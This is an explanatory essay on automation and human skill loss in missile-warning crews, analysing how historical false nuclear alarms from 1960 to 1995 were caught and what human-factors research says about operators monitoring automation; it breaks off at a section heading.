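# Out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity and the loss of raw-data skills in missile-warning crews

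## From sensor returns to a warning

Missile-warning crews watch around the clock for ballistic missile launches and tell their commanders whether a launch threatens their country. They depend on satellites and radars, and on computers that turn the sensors' output into something a person can read in seconds. As the computers do more of the interpreting, the crews see less of the sensor data. In the extreme case, a warning officer (the person on watch who evaluates and reports possible launches) sees only the line "attack in progress, high confidence" on a screen. Can an officer who sees only the computer's conclusion tell when it is wrong?

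Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have asked versions of this question about pilots, plant operators and air traffic controllers since the 1970s. In what they call supervisory control, a machine performs the task, and a person monitors it and steps in when needed. Warning officers have always partly worked this way, since they need instruments to see a launch on the other side of the world, but the amount of processing between the officer and the sensor varies.

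### One launch, step by step

A single intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) fired from Soviet territory towards North America in 1980 would have taken about thirty minutes to arrive. A missile from a submarine could have arrived sooner. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators to the Senate Armed Services Committee, described the system that would have detected the ICBM.

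Shortly after launch, an infrared satellite detects the heat of the burning motor. Its sensor produces a stream of heat intensities, each tied to a location and time. These are raw data, meaning sensor output that software has not yet interpreted. Most of the stream has nothing to do with missiles, so software discards readings below a threshold. It then compares the rest with the infrared signatures of earlier Soviet launches. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can give similar readings. If engineers set the threshold high, the system may miss a launch, but a low threshold swamps the crews with irrelevant detections. Hart and Goldwater called the balance "a continuing problem".

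A worked example in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) shows why the balance is so awkward when the dangerous event is rare. Suppose an alarm catches 99.9% of real hazards and also goes off in 5.9% of the cases where there is no hazard. If one case in a thousand is hazardous, Bayes' theorem gives the chance that any particular alarm is real:

(0.999 × 0.001) / (0.999 × 0.001 + 0.059 × 0.999) ≈ 0.017

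When an event occurs in one case in a thousand, only about one alarm in sixty from a very good detector is correct. Nuclear attacks are much rarer than that. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, US command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about harmless detections or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America, but none concerned a real attack.

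A single hot spot is not enough to identify a launch, so tracking software links detections from successive moments and checks whether their combined motion matches that of a rising missile. It also smooths the path. *Flight to the Future* (National Research Council, 1997) describes the same change in air traffic control. Aircraft seemed to fly raggedly on older radar displays because of the way the equipment sampled and drew their positions, and controllers smoothed the paths in their heads. Software now does this for them. Its designers try to preserve genuine deviations, but a controller looking at a smooth track cannot tell what the software removed.

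The product of all this is a single-sensor report, a processed message from one satellite system or radar stating what that sensor detected.

After a few minutes the missile's motor burns out and the infrared source disappears. Several minutes after the satellite detects it, the missile rises into view of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a set of three northern radar sites. A radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes, so its raw data are echo strengths at each direction and distance. The software again applies a threshold and builds a track. The missile is now coasting and gravity largely determines its path, so a few good measurements are enough to predict where it will land.

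Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985) lists the contents of one such report, from the Pave Paws radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles: the type of object, the launch time, the predicted time and place of impact, and the site responding. The radar operator also reported how confident he or she was that the report was valid. That judgment came from a person close to the sensor, whereas the software itself produces the "high confidence" in a machine's assessment.

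Dual phenomenology means confirming a launch by two different physical effects, usually infrared heat and radar reflection. The idea is that whatever causes a false alarm in one kind of sensor should not cause one in the other. Sunlight glinting off high cloud can resemble a rocket motor in the infrared, but it produces no radar echo that moves like a missile. Orbiting debris produces an echo but has no burning motor. Hart and Goldwater treated this cross-check as fundamental to the system's design. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, no significant action normally followed a satellite detection until another source had verified it, unless a single source provided early and substantial evidence.

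The satellite and radar reports came together at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado. A person or a computer has to compare times, places and directions to work out whether the launch the satellite detected and the object the radar detected are the same missile. Engineers call this correlation. Software can then merge the matched reports into a fused assessment, a single machine-produced judgment based on several sensors. In 1980 a person, NORAD's commander, still made the final judgment on whether the available data showed a threat. The command director on duty spoke to the sensor sites and told the other command posts over a conference line whether the launch threatened North America.

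### What an officer sees at each level

The same missile looks very different depending on where along this chain the officer's screen takes its data. The entries below are illustrative.

| Level | What the officer sees | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Infrared intensities by place and time; radar echoes by direction and distance | Little, apart from detail too fine for the sensor to record |
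| Single-sensor report | One missile, launched at 02:10, impact expected at 02:40 in a given area, with the name of the sensor | Readings below the threshold, the roughness of the track, the explanations the software rejected |
| Fused assessment | Attack in progress, high confidence | Which sensor contributed what, when each one reported, whether any of them disagreed |

An officer who sees separate satellite and radar reports side by side can notice that the satellite shows a hundred missiles and the radar shows none. A fused assessment hides that disagreement unless the display also shows what each sensor reported. To notice that a "missile" is actually reflected sunlight that crossed the detection threshold, an officer needs the raw data and must know what reflected sunlight looks like in it.

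These levels overlap, which accounts of older systems can obscure. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the satellites and Pave Paws sent data "directly" to all four major command posts. But the system they described also had computers at the ground stations and alongside the sensors, and they said duty officers had two separate computations of a submarine-launched attack, one from the sensors and one from NORAD. The direct feed was less processed than NORAD's version, but it did not show raw returns.

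The direct display was still valuable because it gave the other posts evidence that did not pass through NORAD's equipment, whose errors someone needed to catch. If that equipment garbled a message about submarine-launched missiles, the direct display would not show the same error, and crews made good use of this in the false alarms of June 1980. The northern radars that tracked ICBMs sent their data only to NORAD. The other three posts received only NORAD's results from those radars, so a radar confirmation and a NORAD processing error would have reached them over the same line.

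Processing is still necessary. Nobody can watch a hemisphere's worth of infrared readings or work out an impact point by eye in the time available, and Hart and Goldwater said bluntly that the task was impossible without computers and fast communications. Processing can also catch errors by comparing sensors, which the National Research Council lists among the operations that automation can perform on raw data, along with filtering, mathematical transformation and estimates of confidence. A crew with only raw data would miss real launches and see imaginary ones. The dispute is over what the officer should receive besides the processed result.

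### Bainbridge's ironies

Doubts about supervisory control usually start from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants. Bainbridge argued that designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge thought people were badly placed to do either.

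Taking over from automation requires more skill than normal operation, because something has already gone wrong. But physical skills deteriorate without use, and operators find it harder to recall how the process behaves when they rarely need that knowledge. They also develop this knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge noted that former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of the day, and that there was some concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. Experienced operators who lose a skill through disuse suffer skill decay, whereas their successors have an unformed skill, one they never acquired because automation already did the task during their training and early work.

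Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge's argument most relevant to a fused assessment concerns computers installed because they weigh more factors than a person can, faster and more precisely. The operator cannot check in real time that such a computer is following its rules correctly, and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because if human judgment was not good enough to make the decision in the first place, it is unclear on what basis the operator would overrule the machine.

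Bainbridge's argument draws on some studies, but the point about generations was a worry with no measurements behind it. A warning post also differs from an industrial plant in some respects. Bainbridge allowed that operators who face frequent alarms get plenty of practice at thinking about the process, and the American posts averaged about four routine conferences a day in 1979 and about twelve a day in early 1980. Whether this practice taught crews to read sensor data depends on what information they had in front of them while they conferred.

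Bainbridge reported that manual plant operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A missile-warning crew may not have that long, because an ICBM's entire flight lasts about half an hour.

Recent work still builds on the paper. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) starts from it, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply it to people who oversee AI agents, software that carries out multi-step tasks with some autonomy. They argue that a person who reviews only the outputs cannot reliably catch the errors. Their article is a position paper, largely about text and code with no single correct answer. A count of incoming missiles is a much simpler output, so their argument applies only loosely to missile warning.

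### Three losses under one name

The phrase "out of the loop" predates Bainbridge's paper. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues found it in a 1972 Goodyear Aerospace patent that described a computer directing aircraft while leaving the controller out (*The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, 2018). The loop is probably the engineer's control loop, in which a controller senses a change, responds and senses the result. Between 1979 and 1981, the psychologist Christopher Wickens and a colleague, Kessel, published experiments in which pilots outside the manual control loop detected changes in the system's handling more slowly and recovered from them less well.

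Wickens's longer term, "out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity", means the reduced ability of a person who has been supervising automation to notice its failure, diagnose it and take over. Its scope varies between sources. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) included failure to notice, failure to understand and "de-skilling", and attributed some of the failure to understand to automation that does not show what it is doing. A similar set of slides on the National Academies website describes the syndrome only in terms of lost awareness. Merat and colleagues found the same inconsistency in driving research, where some authors meant hands off the wheel and others meant a wandering mind.

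For missile warning it pays to keep three losses apart.

Situation awareness, in the standard account by the engineer Mica Endsley, consists of perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. For the launch above, an officer with situation awareness sees two reports, understands that they describe one missile and expects impact in twenty minutes. During a shift, an officer can lose this awareness in an hour and regain it in less.

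A person's skill in reading data changes over months or years. In its model of how controllers recover from a failure, the National Research Council separates this skill from awareness, though a decline in either slows the response. Skill can decline while awareness improves. For example, software that projects aircraft paths may give a controller a clearer picture of the traffic while eroding the controller's ability to project those paths unaided. A good fused display could likewise keep a warning officer better informed while the software works, but leave the officer less able to judge the data when it fails.

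An officer's access to the sensor data depends on whether the equipment delivers the returns to their post in time and in a usable form, not on their alertness or training.

Access, skill and awareness need different remedies. Restoring access takes communication links, screens and permission to see the data. Bainbridge passed on a suggestion that plants wire the main measurements straight to displays and keep software displays for the detail. Skill takes practice with feedback, on real data or a simulator. Awareness is harder to supply. Wickens proposed showing operators the raw data that the automation is processing, which should help an officer who looks at them. But the National Research Council warned that displaying what the automation is doing may be necessary but not sufficient, because people seem to remember the state of a system better when they have made active choices about it.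 The officer may therefore also need to do some of the work.

Crews can lose access to raw sensor data or the skill to read it, and a remedy for one loss can be useless against the other. An officer who has never learned to tell a rocket motor from reflected sunlight cannot use a raw infrared feed, and a simulator course does not help an officer whose post receives only the fused assessment. The two losses also reinforce each other over time. Once a post stops receiving sensor data, its officers have nothing to practise on, and their replacements may never learn to read it. Engineers could reconnect the feed fairly quickly, but by then there might be nobody left on the watch who could read it or teach others to.

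## How earlier crews caught false warnings

Documents that officials wrote at the time of earlier false warnings mostly describe officers looking at a second processed display, telephoning somebody who had one, or deciding that the reported attack made no sense. Yet the worry about fused assessments rests partly on the belief that earlier crews caught false warnings by reading sensor data. Forden wrote in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, an account for the American broadcaster PBS, that US officers reviewed "the raw data" in both 1979 and 1980.

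An officer needs different skills to catch a false warning from returns, from a second feed or from context. To catch one from returns, the officer looks at heat intensities or radar echoes and recognises that no missile produced them. To catch one from a second feed, the officer compares the warning with another report that did not pass through the faulty equipment. To catch one from context, the officer relies on knowledge of the world or of how a real attack would unfold.

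### The everyday traffic

Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979, in which duty officers at the four main command posts discussed what the sensors were showing. The officers held another 78 conferences that year, roughly one every five days, about detections that might have been threats to North America. In the first half of 1980, there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats.

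If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, the next step was a threat assessment conference. This brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started precautions to help US forces survive an attack. There were four of these conferences in 1979 and 1980. A missile attack conference, the highest level, would have included the president, and nobody had ever called one.

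A radar at Mount Hebo caused the conference of 3 October 1979 when it picked up a falling rocket body and generated a false report of a submarine-launched missile, with a predicted impact. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the call made Odom wonder how to use the four or five minutes that remained.

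The threat assessment conference of 15 March 1980 concerned four real missiles, which Soviet forces had launched from the Kuril Islands as part of their training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported to the White House that the possible impact points for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Stray test data caused the conference of 9 November 1979, and a faulty chip caused the one of 3 June 1980. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) also lists a conference on 6 June 1980. But the White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, put the alarm below the level of a threat assessment conference, so there were probably four such conferences in all.

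Errors inside the computers and communications equipment were much rarer than the routine conferences and caused none of them. NORAD's spokesmen guessed that such errors happened two or three times a year, and nobody kept records of them before June 1980. Duty officers therefore had constant practice at judging ambiguous detections and hardly any at recognising a false attack warning produced by a computer error. If crews regularly caught false warnings by reading returns, they most likely did so in the routine conferences, but Hart and Goldwater counted those conferences without describing how the officers resolved them.

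### Thule and the Moon, 1960

The radar site at Thule in Greenland, the first of the three northern sites, began operating on 1 October 1960, and on 5 October the Moon rose through its two fans of radar energy. Fixed antennas projected one fan at 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees. A missile would rise through the lower fan and then the upper one, which would give the site's computers enough data to estimate its path and predict where it would land.

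At NORAD the alarm went to level five, the highest at the time. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the Air Defense Command's official history, nobody acted on it because no impact predictions followed, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. They were checking one processed output against another. If missiles were on their way, the computer should have been able to predict where they would land.

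NORAD's staff seem to have had no echoes to look at. Ray lists the main items on their display as calculated launch and impact areas, a five-minute summary of the threat, the time until the next impact, the condition of the radar sites, signs of jamming, and the alarm level. That list describes the display after engineers completed the data links in December, so the staff may have seen less in October.

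The echoes contained good evidence against an attack. The upper fan raised its alarm about twenty minutes after the lower one. Planners of the period expected a Soviet missile to complete its flight in 33 to 46 minutes, so it could not have spent twenty minutes climbing a few degrees. In Radomes' *BMEWS*, Gene McManus, a former technician at Thule, recalled that the angles, speeds and Doppler shifts (changes in frequency caused by an object's motion) did not fit a real threat either. By his account, the number of returns overwhelmed the computer. Neither Ray nor McManus says that the crew on duty used any of this evidence to reject the alarm.

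Brainerd Holmes, an engineer with the system's contractor, RCA, apparently did reason from the signals. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* credits him with realising, from a description of the signals over the telephone at his home in New Jersey, that the pulses had reached the Moon and come back after 2.6 seconds. A radar sends out many pulses in that time, so a late echo from the Moon can look like a prompt echo from something much nearer. Of the five incidents, this is the closest to someone catching a false warning from the radar returns. But Holmes was an expert diagnosing the cause, and Ray's account suggests that NORAD had its own reason to disbelieve the warning.

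Other details of the story are less reliable. McManus writes that the doors of NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain complex closed for several hours, but the complex did not open until 1966. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, says the warning came with 99.9% certainty, whereas Ray mentions only the alarm level. The newspaper Amerikai Magyar Szó (1961) reported that Air Marshal Slemon, the Canadian officer in charge of NORAD that day, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York. The question was sensible and may have helped, but Ray does not mention it.

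Engineers then stopped the Moon's echoes from reaching the computer. According to McManus, they shifted the receivers' frequency every second and a half, so that the receivers were tuned to a different frequency by the time an echo returned. Vehicles near the antennas and test equipment also caused false alarms, but only in one fan at a time, and NORAD's staff did not overreact to those. Satellites and their fragments crossed both fans, until another modification in July 1961 removed their echoes too.

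### Test data in the live system, 1979

On the morning of 9 November 1979, NORAD's display showed a mass Soviet missile attack. A test scenario had got into the live warning computers, which automatically passed the warning to the other command posts. These included the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the US bombers and land-based missiles, and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. The scenario was designed to be realistic, and Wright (2015) wrote in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that there was "no mistaking the signatures" of an all-out attack.

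The best early account is a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter, which Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded to superiors at the White House. Brown admitted that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was not real. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon, however, noticed anomalies within sixty seconds because they received some warning information directly from the sensors. NORAD's staff began to see inconsistencies after about a minute. The infrared satellites and the radars were working normally, but the satellites had produced no displays to match the attack, and the radars had detected no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way.

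Brown reported on the condition of the sensors as well as the fact that they had detected nothing. This matters because a blank satellite display could mean either that there had been no launches or that the link had failed. Only an officer who knows that the satellite and the link are working can treat a blank display as evidence that there were no launches.

Forden's term "raw data" seems loose for this comparison. Brown wrote about displays and direct paths for warning information, and the memorandum doesn't describe officers inspecting heat intensities.

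Accounts differ on how long it took to identify the warning as false. Brown said the conclusive judgment came less than six minutes after the first alarm. Air & Space Forces Magazine says NORAD realised and corrected the error in only three minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the test data ran for three minutes and that eight minutes passed before NORAD said it was confident that no attack was under way. These figures may measure different things. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD's officers later told Senator Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start. That is a little hard to reconcile with Brown's memorandum, and hindsight may have affected the officers' recollection.

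Wright also thinks that low tension between the two countries made officers sceptical from the beginning. This is plausible, but Brown's explanation to Carter rests on the sensors and does not mention politics. Nor was the scepticism strong enough to stop the first precautions. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. (Wright adds that bomber crews went to their aircraft, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had received orders to raise their alert.)

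Test data reached the live system twice more within four months, and crews caught it differently. On 5 March 1980, during simulations at a new Pave Paws site, software took a simulated target for a real one. The site was not yet in service, so nobody could treat its report as valid. The next day, an operator in Australia set a switch wrongly during a satellite test, and simulated data went out as real. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) reports that users recognised the error at once because they were expecting test data. They had all received 72 hours' notice and were on an open voice line, with warning lights showing that a test was under way.

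NORAD eventually built a separate $16 million test facility so that engineers no longer had to test software on the live system.

### The faulty chip, 1980

The false alarms of June 1980 are the best documented. They were also unusually easy to check, because the fault that caused them left all the sensor data intact.

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to test the lines. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A chip in the equipment that assembled the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so 000 might become 002 or 200. NORAD's main computer, which was separate from this equipment, had correctly found no attack.

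A small version of the fault appeared on 28 May. Then, at about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, where the staff had no sign of a launch. Meanwhile, SAC's duty controller sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then after a while showed a launch of Soviet ICBMs. Later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles too.

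The evidence was spread across the four posts as follows.

| Command post | What NORAD's messages showed | What else the officers had |
|---|---|---|
| NORAD, Colorado | The staff could not see the outgoing messages | Reports from all the sensors, with no missiles |
| SAC, Nebraska | Two missiles, then more, then none, then ICBMs | Direct satellite and Pave Paws displays, with no missiles |
| National Military Command Center, Pentagon | Submarine-launched missiles, at different times and in different numbers | The same direct displays, with no missiles |
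| Alternate center, Maryland | No missiles | The same direct displays, with no missiles |

NORAD's staff were the best qualified to resolve the false alerts, but they were the only ones who could not see the faulty message. They had assumed that the other posts' screens matched their own. In the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), Brown told Carter that this isolation had delayed the resolution, and that fixing it beforehand would have prevented or shortened the alerts. NORAD's full access to the sensor data was not enough to catch this error, because its staff also had to talk to the people who could see the faulty message.

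Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, for three reasons.

First, the sensors had detected nothing. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw this by comparing two screens, one fed by NORAD and the other by the satellites and Pave Paws. A NORAD chronology, Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), also records no detections by any sensor and no reports in the direct Pave Paws data. Forden again wrote that officers reviewed raw data, but the direct displays showed data that had already been processed. An officer needed very little skill in reading returns to see that one screen showed many missiles and the other showed none.

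The comparison was less complete for ICBMs, because the northern radars reported only to NORAD. On 6 June SAC's screen showed about two thousand missiles as detected by those radars. SAC's officers could still check their direct satellite display, which should have shown any real launches, but they had to rely on NORAD for the radar data.

Second, the apparent attack did not follow a logical sequence. Officers expected satellite warnings to arrive before radar warnings. Missiles in flight also do not disappear and return as a different number, but Forden describes the displays going from two missiles to none and then to 200. Officers can make this check without a second feed. However, it worked because the chip was failing at random, and the realistic scenario of the previous November would have passed the check.

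Third, the posts were receiving different numbers. All of them should have received the same assessment from NORAD, so the disagreement pointed to a fault in the messages. However, in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, Bowsher (1985), the head of the GAO, testified that NORAD's computers and those at the other posts did not process data identically, so their assessments could differ even when the inputs were the same. The Air Force had recognised this in 1980, and about half of the differences remained in 1985. Some disagreement was therefore possible in a real attack too, which weakens the argument, although it is unlikely that one post would have shown 200 missiles and another none.

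SAC still started its engines, because its duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers and tankers on any indication of a missile attack, whatever a second screen showed. Hart and Goldwater defended the move as prudent, since bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape. Afterwards SAC changed the instructions so that, under most conditions, the duty officer had to compare data coming directly from the sensors with NORAD's data before alerting the force. According to NORAD's chronology, SAC would not act until it had medium or high confidence from NORAD or direct sensor data. Officers could already compare the two feeds before this change, but no rule required them to do so before acting.

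On 3 June, the duty officer at the Pentagon called the senior conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference automatically started certain precautions, so the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that nothing was happening.

On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and reproduced it. SAC's crews started their engines again. The duty officers opened a missile display conference and closed it about two minutes later, whereas the episode three days earlier had lasted around half an hour. It helped that they had just seen the same thing happen and that the posts had set up a continuous telephone conference after the first incident.

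Robert Gates, later defense secretary, described a false warning that probably also happened in June 1980. He wrote that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. June fits better because Forden places the November alarm shortly before nine in the morning, and a chip turning zeros into 2s could produce the number 2,200. If the calls came in June, a report that sensors showed no launches exposed that false alarm at the White House too.

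Hart and Goldwater were pleased with how people had performed, but they asked whether the crews could have dealt with a real attack that arrived just after a burst of stray data. There was "an air of confusion" after the crews decided the data were wrong. A crew that has correctly dismissed one warning, and is busy looking for its cause, may be slow to believe the next.

It was also partly luck that the sensors showed no missiles. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, pointed out that a false alert could have coincided with a Soviet missile test. The launches from the Kuril Islands had taken place less than three months earlier. If the chip had failed that night, officers at SAC would have checked their direct displays and seen real missiles.

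NORAD's repairs addressed the specific fault. It installed a display of outgoing messages and an alarm that sounded whenever a warning went out. It also stopped testing the lines with blank attack warnings and added stronger error checks. Bowsher reported in 1985 that false events had not stopped.

### Serpukhov-15, 1983

Soviet warning satellites looked at the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. Their designers hoped this would reduce false alarms from clouds and snow. Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, the Sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected strong sunlight into the sensor. The system, which had entered service only the year before, reported several launches from the United States.

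Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge at Serpukhov-15, the bunker that monitored the satellites. He later said he refused to pass the alert to his superiors because nobody starts a war "with only five missiles". He had been told repeatedly in training to expect a massive strike. Petrov caught the error from context, which depended on the error being small. Forden suggests that if the reflections had looked like hundreds of launches, the Soviet Union might have fired its own missiles by mistake. The same reasoning would have led Petrov to dismiss a real attack with five missiles.

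A satellite image would be the best candidate for raw data that could have exposed the false warning. Operators who saw no rocket flames where the computer reported launches would have been checking the software against something close to its input. Forden doesn't mention operators having such images, and the reason he quotes from Petrov is about the number of missiles. That reason did not depend on an image, though one might have strengthened Petrov's doubt.

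The published explanations also differ over who made the decision. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) says Petrov defied protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow. Forden also reports the refusal, but suggests that the Russian command may not have wanted to start a war based on data from a new system. If Petrov kept the alert to himself, the command had no decision to make. In either case, distrust of a new system is another judgment based on context.

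### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. It climbed to nearly 930 miles, heading away from Russia. Russian radar operators tracked it correctly, but it flew like an American Trident missile, which a submarine might fire to blind Russia's radars with a nuclear explosion at high altitude. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had for the first time activated his "nuclear football", the device that let him confer with his military advisers and follow events.

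Unlike in the earlier cases, the rocket was real and the equipment was working properly. The radar returns showed an object rising fast, and closer attention to them would only have confirmed that. The crew needed to know what the rocket was for, and they would have known if the notification the launching side issued beforehand had reached the right people in time.

Forden argues that satellites resolved the alarm. Russia still had continuous satellite coverage of the American missile fields, so Yeltsin's display "must have shown" that no massive attack was coming. Forden's wording presents this as an inference about what Yeltsin saw. Satellites watching those fields could not show whether a submarine near Norway had fired a Trident, but they could show that no ICBMs were following it, which made a surprise attack much less likely.

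### Returns, a second feed or context

The table sorts the incidents by the evidence that the records credit with settling them, and includes the two tests of March 1980.

| Incident | What the machine reported | What settled it | Kind of catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, October 1960 | An alarm at the highest level | No impact predictions followed | Context |
| Test data, November 1979 | A mass attack, with over 200 submarine-launched missiles | Working satellites and radars showed nothing | Second feed |
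| Tests, March 1980 | Simulated data as real | One site was not in service; users expected the other test | Context |
| Faulty chip, June 1980 | Changing numbers of missiles | Silent sensors, an illogical sequence, disagreement between posts | Second feed and context |
| Serpukhov-15, September 1983 | About five missiles | Too few for a believable attack | Context |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | One rocket resembling a Trident | Probably satellites that showed no wider attack | Second feed, by inference |

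Some of these placements are debatable. At Thule the crew compared an alarm with a missing prediction. This counts as context because they relied on their knowledge of what should accompany a real attack. It was hardly a second feed, since both outputs came from the same radar and computers. The disagreement between posts in June 1980 is harder to place. The officers were comparing copies of one message, which helped only because the chip had corrupted the copies differently.

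No incident belongs firmly under returns. Holmes's telephone diagnosis comes closest, and a visual check at Serpukhov-15 would count if there were better evidence that one took place. The best-documented catches came from a second feed. Officers needed little skill at interpreting sensor data to make them, but they did need a screen that did not depend on NORAD's computers, knowledge that the sensors behind it were working, and a telephone line to the other posts.

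## Losing track of the situation while monitoring

A second screen only helps an officer who looks at it and understands what it shows. Even fully trained people can lose track of events within a single shift when they monitor automation. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society in 2000, Endsley said this happens because people stop watching closely, they process information passively, and automation changes the feedback they receive.

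### Attention, feedback and passive processing

Operators' attention can lapse because the work is tedious or because they trust the computer too much, which is called complacency. Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, declines over a quiet watch, hence the half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited. Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe complacent operators as expecting the computer to work flawlessly, usually because it nearly always has. Rest breaks should help tired operators but will not reduce complacency.

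In one experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while either they or an automated system handled a set of engine gauges. They detected 70% of engine malfunctions when they handled the gauges themselves, but less than 40% when they monitored the automation. Pilots monitoring the automation did somewhat better, but still detected less than 60%. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on how people detect failures, adds that the same researchers found people missed more failures as the automation became more reliable. This is a problem for missile warning, since nobody would want to make the system less reliable to keep the crew alert.

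The evidence from driving is less consistent, so Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled studies of people supervising partly automated cars. Some researchers had found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the automation on. Some had found that mental workload was about the same as in ordinary driving, while others had found that it was unsuitable for the task.

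Vigilance matters more when a failure is hard to notice. People detect signals better when they are strong, long-lasting and frequent. Nobody at NORAD needed unusual vigilance to notice the mass attack that appeared on the display in 1979. In a 1968 simulator study that Gawron describes, however, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, but only 5 of 216 in which it slowly steered off course. Without a caution light, they took about sixteen seconds on average to notice that the autopilot had stopped and seven to notice that it was steering off course. A broken satellite link is like the stopped autopilot, because the screen stays blank as it would on any quiet night.

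Automation can also hide the signs of trouble. In 1985 an engine on a China Airlines 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated, so the crew did not realise how serious the problem was until the autopilot was no longer in control and the jet fell thousands of feet. Kaber and Endsley use this example, though they date it to 1989. A fused assessment could similarly hide a disagreement between sensors.

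Passive processing is harder to observe. A person who is given an answer can accept it without connecting the facts that support it, which they would have to do to work it out themselves. They may still see every fact on the display.

A 1995 accident near Cali, Colombia, shows how a crew can see information without understanding their situation. The crew of an American Airlines 757, whom Endsley described as highly experienced, entered "R" in the flight computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. The computer's database used R for a beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned away from Cali. According to Endsley, the crew took more than a minute to notice the turn and then spent several minutes trying to work out what had happened. They knew their altitude, but nothing indicates that they knew how close the ground was, and the aircraft hit a mountain.

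### The 1995 navigation experiment

An experiment that Endsley and a colleague, Kiris, published in 1995 helps to separate these explanations. Participants made decisions in a simulated car-navigation task, with or without an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend a choice. Endsley and Kiris compared five levels of control:

1. The participant decided without help.
2. The expert system made suggestions and the participant decided.
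3. The expert system decided, but needed the participant's consent.
4. The expert system decided unless the participant vetoed it.
5. The expert system decided alone.

The expert system then failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves. Endsley and Kiris measured how long they took to decide and assessed their situation awareness with questions. Some questions tested whether participants had taken in the basic facts, and others whether they understood what those facts meant for the task.

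Participants who had given up more control took longer to decide after the failure and had poorer awareness. Intermediate levels of control reduced these effects. Participants using the automation knew the basic facts roughly as well as those working by hand, but understood less of what those facts meant. If boredom or misplaced trust had stopped them from looking at the display, they should have missed the facts as well. Endsley and Kiris therefore concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause.

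This experiment applies more directly to missile warning than most of the research does, because the participants judged a situation and made a choice rather than controlling a vehicle. A warning officer could similarly report the correct number of missiles on the screen without considering whether the radars should have detected them by then. But the expert system in the experiment stopped helping when it failed, while a faulty warning system may keep producing assessments that look normal. The officer would then have no sign that it was time to take over.

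### Steering a system and watching it

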